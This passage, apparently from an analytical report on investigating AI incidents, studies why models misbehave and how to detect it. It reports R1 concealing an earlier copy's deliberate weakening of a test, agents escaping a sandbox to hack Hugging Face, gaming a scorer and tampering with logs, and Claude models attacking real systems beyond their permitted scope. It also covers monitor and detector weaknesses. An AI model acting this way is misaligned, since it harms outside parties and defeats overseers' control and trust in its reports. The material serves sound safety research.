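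| Move the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Warn that disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
| Remove several of the motives together | About 3% |

The ethical concern had the largest effect of any single motive, but no single motive explains the behaviour. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between 65 and 54 per cent would be about 7 percentage points, so that 11-point drop would be unconvincing by itself. The 30-point drop to 35 per cent would be more than four standard errors.

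Testing one change at a time can also hide a cause. Moving the client to Sweden made little difference while other reasons to disclose remained. After the researchers removed several of these, including a cue that the email was misleading, the same change reduced disclosure from 19 to 3 per cent.

How often the model disclosed the surveillance also depended on the recipient. It did so in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board, but only 29 per cent of those to a reporter, 23 per cent to a regulator and 11 per cent to landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model was mainly protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. That fits the pattern well, although a regulator may also have seemed less in need of a warning. When they asked the model to explain 70 of its disclosures to investors, it chose protecting the recipient as the reason every time. This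 adds little support for their conclusion, because the only other specific answer they offered was holding the company to account.

It can be hard to know what a counterfactual has changed. Replacing people with vehicles might also make the surveillance seem more lawful or less risky for investors. To check, the researchers had the model give reasons for its edits. After the change, it no longer mentioned human rights, and the share of runs in which it gave ethical reasons fell from 84 to 26 per cent. The change had therefore weakened the motive it targeted but not removed it. In another scenario, about displacing people to build infrastructure, a general statement that everything was lawful cut disclosure from 62 to 33 per cent. The researchers could not fully explain why legality mattered so much more there.

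### Stated reasons and actual causes

A model's explanation of its own action can be wrong. In the email case, the model cited investor protection in all of its disclosures and legal compliance in 97 per cent, but removing the ethical content had a much larger effect than changing either factor. When the researchers made the model rank its motives, it put human rights first, which fits the counterfactual results better.

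The chain of thought can also be misleading. A model asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X may answer yes to both and write a plausible argument each time. In one set of tests, GPT-4o-mini rationalised contradictory answers this way at a rate of 13 per cent, compared with 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning turned on. Both models are now old, and simple comparison questions are a poor guide to how faithfully a model explains a long series of actions.

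A chain of thought may not reflect a model's real reasons for acting, which is a serious problem if investigators treat it as a true account of those reasons, but less of one if they use it to generate hypotheses. In Aditya and Gerson's work on DeepSeek R1, for example, the model found a note from an earlier copy of itself. That copy had secretly made a test too easy so that nobody would use the model in weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9 per cent of runs. In its chain of thought, R1 often argued that it should be consistent with its earlier copy.

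When the researchers changed the note's author to a whistleblowing developer, concealment fell to 7.4 per cent. In the other models they tested, the same change reduced it by no more than half. They then restored the original note and repeatedly regenerated any sentence in R1's reasoning about being the same model. Concealment fell to 33 per cent, so those sentences contributed to it. Without a readable chain of thought, the researchers might never have considered this explanation. A developer whose future models reason in a form that people can't read would need another way to find hypotheses.

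### Models that recognise a test

If a model realises it is being tested, its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere. Aditya and Gerson found that Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10 per cent of runs, and disclosed the surveillance about as often in those runs as in the others. This is reassuring, but the comparison misses any suspicion the model didn't write down.

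Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Researchers have seen Google's Gemini models notice that a scenario was testing for a particular bad action and then take that action on purpose, as if playing a part. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to sabotage the work. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs, often because they played a role too eagerly or pursued the goal too hard.

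Gram includes an investigator agent, an AI system that runs targeted experiments to find out what causes the misbehaviour. The agent automates the most laborious step of the protocol, although Lindner and colleagues call it experimental. When they made the scenarios more realistic and removed hints that encouraged misbehaviour, sabotage tended to fall almost to zero. If the models had been behaving well only because they recognised the tests, greater realism should have increased sabotage. But models may still recognise a more realistic simulation, and removing the hints could account for much of the drop.

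### Reading human motives into models

Words such as "laziness" and "loyalty" may suggest a human mind where there is only a pattern of responses. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many claims about deception or self-preservation in models go beyond the evidence. The same output can come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a habit of finishing tasks, or a real internal goal. They want researchers to distinguish showing that a behaviour occurs from showing what causes it, which needs stronger evidence.

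Researchers usually have another model grade the outputs, and the result depends on how they set up the grader. Gupta and colleagues regraded the same outputs in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also checked a deception benchmark whose developers reported 97.1 per cent agreement with human graders, and found that 18 per cent of its scenarios lacked the information needed to decide whether the model had deceived anyone.

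Investigators can avoid some of this by defining a motive as a simple factor that predicts behaviour in many situations. On that definition, calling Kimi K2 Thinking lazy means it takes shortcuts more often as the work increases, which investigators can test on a new task. The definition works less well for deciding whether a model knew its user would object, because that is a claim about what the model represents internally. A model might also represent an action as wrong in one part of its calculation while another part produces the action.

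### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their isolated environment during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident mainly involved an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

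For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had unusual access but spent a total of only six days at OpenAI's offices. They say the report notes any redactions OpenAI made that were important to their conclusions.

The August investigation changed the explanation of the agents' motive. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, and may not have regarded this as cheating. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation describes agents that found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then worked for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheats and even tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* describes the reconstructed motive as wanting to understand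 how the scorer worked.

The agents' motive affects the remedy. Moving the answers elsewhere would have removed a reason to steal them, but agents that wanted to understand the scorer would still have had a reason to continue. The attempted tampering makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, though some agents may still have seen the logs as part of the puzzle.

At least one agent objected. A discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong quotes the agent's reasoning that another agent's activity was malicious. The agent then declined to take part. So an agent in that situation could recognise the problem, but this doesn't show that the agents who joined in had recognised it.

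The investigators' conclusions about what happened are firmer than those about why. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, which left an extensive record of their coordination. However, noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Investigators therefore need logs that the agents cannot alter.

The origin of the behaviour is even less certain. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company found that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the incident, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. But OpenAI had limited the outside investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune and Greenblatt. The web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but that is still well after the behaviour emerged. One commenter on LessWrong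 objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to go further and establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

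### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July, Anthropic suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied only on Claude's stated beliefs.

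The investigators read the chain of thought, put questions to the models at different points in the transcripts, examined their activations and reran edited transcripts. The edited transcripts gave the clearest evidence that the models had acted for different reasons:

| Model and its stated view | What the investigators added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5: the internet is simulated | Signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of about 11%, but went beyond its test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% |
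| Claude Mythos 5 | An unambiguous statement that a system was real | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Internal research model: the internet is a replica | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | It backed off in 100% of reruns, compared with 5.5% without the edit |
| Claude Opus 4.7: the company is real but part of the exercise | A record showing a long-established business | It acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the edit |
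| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | The rate fell to 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | The rate fell to zero |

Permission was the deciding factor for Opus 4.7, so clearer limits on the exercise would probably have helped. They might not have been enough for Mythos 5. When the investigators reminded it which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier.

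Mythos 5 also interpreted evidence in a way that favoured continuing. The investigators showed each piece of information from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised only about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. This is good evidence of biased reasoning, which Anthropic identifies as one of two recurring faults, along with recklessness.

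These findings don't fully match researchers' usual definitions of either misalignment or mistake. Mythos 5 stopped attacking by its original route when the text left no doubt that the target was real, so that fact did affect its behaviour. But it continued when the evidence showed only that real harm was likely. Criminal law has long placed recklessness between accident and intentional harm, and investigators of AI models may need a similar category.

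Anthropic is less certain whether Mythos 5 privately doubted its own claims. The model's reasoning called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of them, the output of a tool that translates activations into sentences described the environment as real. Anthropic considers this evidence weak, and such tools can invent explanations. It says it trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This ranking is surprising, since Anthropic's July error came from taking the chain of thought at face value, and the edited transcripts did much to correct that error.

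Anthropic also looked for a cause in training. It found no single root cause, but says it was probably a mistake to leave out some tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a job was impossible. The released version of Mythos 5 had a median score of 4 for biased reasoning, where 10 is worst, while a version trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits had a median of 2.

#### Incidents that nobody can replay exactly

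Real incidents often involve websites and other systems that investigators can't restore to their earlier state or can't safely attack again. In its reruns, Anthropic had another model imitate the replies of outside systems, which may have affected the results. Most of the reruns also started partway through a transcript, so the model's earlier misconduct may have encouraged it to continue.

Anthropic also built simulations from scratch. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act on a real system.

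In a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, none of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flawed scoring systems carried it out in 38 per cent of runs. This supports the idea that such training can lead to similar attacks, although it can't establish what happened inside OpenAI's model.

Anthropic's report is detailed, and the company has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. However, Anthropic was investigating its own products and relied heavily on AI graders. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

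### The dispute over evidence of intent

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals will rarely be enough by itself to persuade a company to take expensive action. Suppose a detector flags an action as deliberate sabotage, but nobody can see how the action would cause harm. Even if the detector had performed well in tests, managers would have to trust a technique few of them understood when the action itself looked harmless. Redwood therefore thinks convincing evidence must ultimately rest on behaviour that people can recognise as bad.

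Internal evidence could help investigators because behaviour alone may not show why a model acted. Kimi K2 Thinking did not hide its workaround, which could mean that it saw nothing wrong or that it recognised the test. A reliable way to read its internal state could distinguish these explanations. A capable model that wanted to avoid detection might also act only when it had a plausible excuse, leaving little behavioural evidence against it.

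Gupta and colleagues point out that detectors trained to recognise deception can be unreliable, because they can react to villainous characters, role-play or talk of high stakes even when the model is honest. Anthropic's results also support Redwood's position for now, because the strongest findings about Mythos 5 came from what the model did when the evidence changed, while the activations only "weakly suggested" hidden doubts.

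Redwood gives internal evidence a supporting role. It could help investigators find an input that makes the model do something plainly harmful, or choose between two interpretations of an action. It might be more convincing if it also predicted what the model did next. Employees who trust the evidence could take less demanding precautions without persuading everyone else. But Redwood warns that an investigator who searches hard enough for a damning input might make any model look misaligned.

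Distillation may provide behavioural evidence about a model that conceals its aims. Redwood Research's *Incriminating misaligned AI models* suggests auditing a distilled copy of the suspect model, as Prasanna and colleagues did. The copy can be useful even if it inherits only some of the misalignment, but to hide that misalignment it would have to inherit the ability to fool auditors almost perfectly, because one slip could give it away. Support for the idea is limited so far, because the technique helped little with models given strict concealment training, which are closer to the ones Redwood worries about.

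## Model forensics and conventional security monitoring compared

Hugging Face discovered the July 2026 intrusion through ordinary security records, before it knew which AI model was behind the attack. Most organisations that run AI models keep similar records because they already monitor their computers for intruders and faults. This monitoring can reveal some model failures sooner than any test of the model itself, but it misses others completely.

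### What conventional monitoring records

| Record | What it contains | Use with a model |
|---|---|---|
| File-integrity alerts | Changes to the hashes, sizes or permissions of chosen files | Works unchanged on weight files |
| Endpoint events | Programs started, commands run and files opened on each machine | Works unchanged, including for commands that an AI agent runs |
| Network events | Which machines connected, when, and how much data they sent | Works unchanged |
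| Account activity | Logins, changes of permission and use of access keys | Works unchanged |
| Central log analysis | Suspicious combinations of events from all these sources | Works, but covers the model's answers only if someone adds them to the logs |
| Service measures | Response times, error rates and load | Shows whether the service is running, but not whether its answers are good |

Service measures are the least useful for models. A failing web server usually returns an error code, which monitoring software can count, but a model returns a false or dangerous answer in the same way as a good one, so the error rate doesn't change. During Anthropic's serving faults in August 2025, for example, a program that only counted errors would have recorded many of the degraded replies as successes.

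A company that wants to monitor the model itself has to record more, including the hash of the model files it loaded, the prompts, the replies and any tool calls. It can send these to the same central log, where an analyst could see that a strange reply came an hour after an unfamiliar login. Prompts and replies often contain confidential information, so the company has to decide who may read them and how long to keep them.

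### Which methods reveal which failures

The table assumes that a company runs the model on its own machines, except in the row on substitution, which is about a customer using someone else's service.

| Failure | Static verification | Dynamic analysis | Conventional monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered file | Yes, if there is a trusted hash or signature | Only if the change affects a tested answer | Yes, if it happens on a monitored machine |
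| Hidden code | Often, if a scanner recognises it | Only if the code runs during the test | Often, once the code runs a command or makes a connection |
| Backdoored fine-tune | Shows which weights changed, but rarely why | Usually only if someone uses the trigger | Rarely, and only through an action that follows |
| Substitution | No, because the customer can't see the server's files | Often for a different model, less reliably for a quantised copy | At most a change in speed |
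| Drift | Shows whether the files have changed | Yes, if someone saved earlier answers | Only if speed or error rates change too |
| Leaked training data | No | Yes, for the passages tested | Only if a filter recognises the text |
| Harmful agent action | No | Can help explain the action | Yes, if the agent acts on a monitored system |
| Stolen weights | No, but can identify a copy that turns up later | Can suggest that another service uses a copy | Yes, if the transfer stands out |

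Static verification and file-integrity monitoring both use hashes to detect an altered model file. Static verification uses a signature to compare the file with the one the developer published, whereas file-integrity monitoring usually compares it with the copy that was on the machine when monitoring began. With that baseline, monitoring will not detect tampering that happened before the company downloaded the model.

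Static verification can't detect the theft of weights, because copying a file doesn't alter it, but network records can reveal it. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 GB, while a 1,000-token reply is about 4 KB of text, so sending out the weights would move as much data as about 3.5 million replies. A transfer that large should stand out on a server that normally sends only text, but could go unnoticed at a company that routinely transfers model files.

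A thief can also train an imitation of the model on its answers, without accessing the weights. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article on responding to attacks on AI systems, explains that such an attacker uses the service as designed, but on a larger scale. Account records would show the number of requests, but a busy legitimate customer might send just as many.

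Preventing theft may be easier than detecting it. Controls on decryption keys, such as the Weight Custody Manifest, can work even on a customer's own machines, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. Companies also risk losing their only copy of a model. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig advises them to back up model weights as rigorously as databases (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*).

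Companies already use data-loss filters that look for patterns such as payment-card numbers in outgoing traffic. Such a filter could catch a card number in a model's reply but wouldn't show where the number came from. The model might have memorised it in training, copied it from a document in the prompt, or made it up. An extraction test without the document would help distinguish between these explanations.

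Static verification helps explain drift mainly by ruling out causes. If the answers have changed but the weight files haven't, the investigator can concentrate on the prompt, the settings and the serving software. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* argues for open-weight models on the grounds that a business that runs its own copy decides when any of these things change. A business that uses a closed service may have to repeat hundreds of tests after an update it didn't ask for.

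Conventional monitoring is weakest against a backdoor in the weights. When ProjectDiscovery's backdoored model disclosed a project's credentials, endpoint software could have recorded the credentials being read. But coding agents read and send files constantly, so an analyst would need another reason to be suspicious.

### Identity and behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced it as a shared set of risk categories, evaluations and controls. The guidance puts static verification first, and its main argument, as quoted by Help Net Security, is that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to check a model's signature before testing the model,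 and to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk.

The argument is sound for checking whether a file is identical to the original. Suppose someone has altered a model so that it misbehaves on one request in ten million. A million randomly chosen test requests would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the misbehaviour, whereas comparing the file's hash with a trusted one would reveal the alteration at once.

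A good "AI trust score" can't show that a model is free of harmful alterations, although a bad one could reveal them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Rohit Valia, the chief executive of the AI security company Tumeryk, nevertheless told SC Media that such a score gives companies a way to verify that a model hasn't been altered. His other advice, to test open models for changes in behaviour as well as for flaws in their code, is more reasonable.

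The guidance goes too far, though, if "what an artifact is" includes the model's ancestry. Tests of a model's outputs can give strong evidence that it descends from a particular base, as the training-order test did for most of the fine-tunes it was tried on. Behavioural evidence may also be the only kind available to a customer who uses the model through an endpoint.

A more serious limitation of static evidence is that an authentic model can still behave badly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's own models, and nobody had to tamper with the weights. F5 Labs researchers, also quoted by Help Net Security, point out that most developers of open-weight models don't disclose their training data, and that users can't be sure the training process was secure. A valid signature only confirms that a user has the same model as everyone else, including any faults introduced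 in training.

Microsoft and NVIDIA accept that checks before deployment can't eliminate problems. They recommend controls such as input filters, output moderation, access restrictions and human oversight, which a company can update faster than a developer can retrain and redistribute a model. They also want companies to keep watching for new variants of the model and new ways to misuse it.

The best reason to establish a model's identity first is that a test result applies only to the model that was tested. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, so a company can't assume that a repackaged copy is as safe as the original. This matters more as published safety scores become common. In December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for measuring and reducing risks in models. Infosecurity Magazine's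 *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* also reports that a public safety index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis now uses the two companies' risk categories. The index is a useful guide only for companies running the version that was scored.

Evaluators of closed models have the same difficulty. They can test the model behind an endpoint, but Help Net Security notes that they can't confirm that the provider serves that model to everyone else.

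### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows unusually clearly what conventional records can and can't establish about an attack by AI agents. The attackers used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the software that processes datasets, which let them run code on one machine. They then gained wider control of that machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters of machines over a weekend.

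#### Detection

Hugging Face collects security events from across its systems and uses a language model to separate serious signals from routine ones. The system flagged the intrusion only after connecting several signals. Morin attributes the detection to spotting unusual behaviour inside the infrastructure rather than to defences at its edge. She works for a cloud security company, but Hugging Face's account supports her explanation.

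The evidence was conventional, although the language model helped sort it. A scanner that examined only model files would have missed the attack, because the malicious code arrived in a dataset.

Hugging Face also changed its alerts afterwards so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests the original alert may not have reached anyone quickly enough over the weekend.

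#### Analysis of the log

The attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face had AI agents go through all of it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The company advises others to choose and vet such a model before they need it.

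The time saving is plausible, but Hugging Face gave no error rate for the analysis. An AI agent could overlook an event or mistake a decoy for real damage. The log also contained text written by the attackers, who could have included instructions to mislead the agent. An investigator should check important conclusions against the original events, particularly any conclusion that an attacker did not touch something.

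The log showed what the attackers did but not which model they were using. When Hugging Face published the disclosure, it still didn't know whether the model was hosted or open-weight. The later work on why the agents acted as they did depended on transcripts held by OpenAI.

#### Checks on models and packages

Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and that its container images (packaged copies of software) and published packages were "verified clean". "Verified clean" is the stronger claim, because it implies that the company checked the software and found no problems. "No evidence of tampering" could mean that the company compared every model with a trusted record, or only that it saw no sign of a change in its logs. Hugging Face did not explain how it checked either group.

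A convincing check would compare each file with a reference that the attackers could not have altered, such as the developer's signature or, for an unsigned model, a copy a user downloaded before the intrusion.

### False alarms when harm is rare

To catch harmful outputs as they happen, a company has to search through many harmless ones. Suppose a model produces a million outputs, 10 of them harmful, and a detector catches 99 per cent of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The detector would flag about 10 harmful outputs and about 1,000 harmless ones.

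| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9.9 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | about 998,990 |

The detector raises about 1,000 false alarms for 10 true ones. The probability that a flagged output is harmful is

P(harmful | flagged) = hs / (hs + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of outputs that are harmful (0.00001), s is the share of harmful outputs that the detector catches (0.99) and f is the false-alarm rate (0.001). The answer is slightly under 1 per cent. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, staff will spend about 84 hours finding 10 harmful outputs, and may start to dismiss alarms without reading them properly.

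Catching every harmful output would add only one-tenth of a true alarm on average, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would remove 900 false alarms. Even good research tools can have rates far above 0.01 per cent. At 0.7 per cent, the highest rate measured for WeightWatch, a million harmless requests would produce about 7,000 false alarms.

A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, the two would share only about one false alarm. In practice, both might flag the same harmless material, such as a security course that discusses malware.

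Conventional monitoring can also narrow the search. Suppose 2,000 of the million outputs, including six of the ten harmful ones, came from sessions that also triggered a network or endpoint alert. Running the detector on those sessions alone would produce about six true alarms and two false ones. It would miss the other four harmful outputs, so the company might review alerts from those sessions immediately and sample the rest more slowly. Hugging Face's detection similarly relied on several signals together.

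### Combining the evidence in incident response

The American standards agency NIST revised its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, in 2025. Revision 3 organises the work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Its recommendations include finding the root cause, protecting the integrity of the evidence and verifying restored systems before returning them to normal use. These apply equally to AI models, but the guide doesn't explain how to examine one.

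Two other resources fill part of that gap. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems, such as poisoning training data, altering a model or copying it through its public service. It follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, so investigators can describe a stolen password and an altered model as stages of one attack. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* adapts conventional incident response to AI systems. It recommends which extra records to keep and provides playbooks for particular kinds of attack.

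The two kinds of work fit together in practice. Suppose a company's purchasing agent, which runs on the company's own machines, pays a fraudulent supplier:

1. The security team suspends the agent's access to payments and preserves the evidence, including the exact prompt and model files.

2. Analysts use account, endpoint and network records to build a timeline. They look for anyone who changed the model, the system prompt or the documents that the agent reads.

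3. An examiner compares the model's files with the signed manifest. If they match, she turns to the prompt, documents and settings. If they don't, she compares the altered weights with the originals.

4. She replays the payment in isolation and changes one thing at a time. If the agent stops paying when she removes a particular invoice, the invoice may contain hidden instructions.

5. Analysts search the logs for other payments with the same cause.

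6. The team restores the system, verifies the files again and repeats the test that exposed the fault. If the cause was an invoice, restoring the model alone would fix nothing.

The Legal 500 argues that system logs and file-integrity checks are not much help when an AI system leaves no reliable forensic records. That is fair for poisoned training data, because the attack may have happened months before anyone noticed its effects, but too sweeping for attacks on AI systems in general. File-integrity checks can detect altered weights, and Hugging Face reconstructed an attack by AI agents largely from its logs.

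It sensibly advises companies to have access to people who understand both machine learning and digital forensics, and to rehearse incidents that don't fit the usual pattern of stolen records. For example, a poisoned model might make bad decisions about thousands of people without exposing any of their data. It would then be hard to say how many people the incident affected, or whether the law requires the company to notify them.

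The article's claim that extracting a model's weights gives the thief no personal data is less convincing. If the model memorised personal records in training, the thief could take unlimited time to extract them, without the provider's output filters. A company whose weights are stolen should therefore test what the model has memorised before deciding that it has nothing to report.

### What customers of closed models need in their contracts

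In *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Shivam compares using a closed model to renting a car without being allowed to examine its engine. After an incident, the provider holds most of the evidence, and The Legal 500 warns that the provider's contract may not require it to cooperate with an investigation.

The Legal 500 advises customers to make sure their contracts cover model integrity, supply chain attacks and cooperation after an incident. The table lists more specific suggested terms, based on the evidence needed for the methods in earlier sections.

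| Term | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| A record of which model version, precision and settings handled each request | Whether the provider substituted or changed the model |
| Notice of changes to the model, system prompt or filters | Why the answers drifted |
| Preservation of logs on request, for a fixed period | What happened before the provider's normal deletion date |
| Disclosure of hidden instructions and, where available, the chain of thought | Why the model took an action |
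| The right to replay the incident on the original version | Whether a proposed cause really changes the behaviour |
| Access for an independent examiner under a confidentiality agreement | Whether the weights match the provider's records |
| Prompt notice if someone steals or alters the weights | Whether the customer should stop using the model |

A small customer probably couldn't negotiate all of these terms, and a provider has legitimate reasons to refuse some. Keeping every old version available is expensive, logs can contain other customers' data, and few providers would give an outsider their weights. The first three are more realistic because they mostly cover records that the provider already has or could easily create.

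The customer would still have to trust those records. To check them independently, she would need hardware attestation, an examiner with access to the provider's systems, or a proof of inference. Without any of these, she can compare the records with her own logs and saved test answers, and ask the provider to explain any differences.
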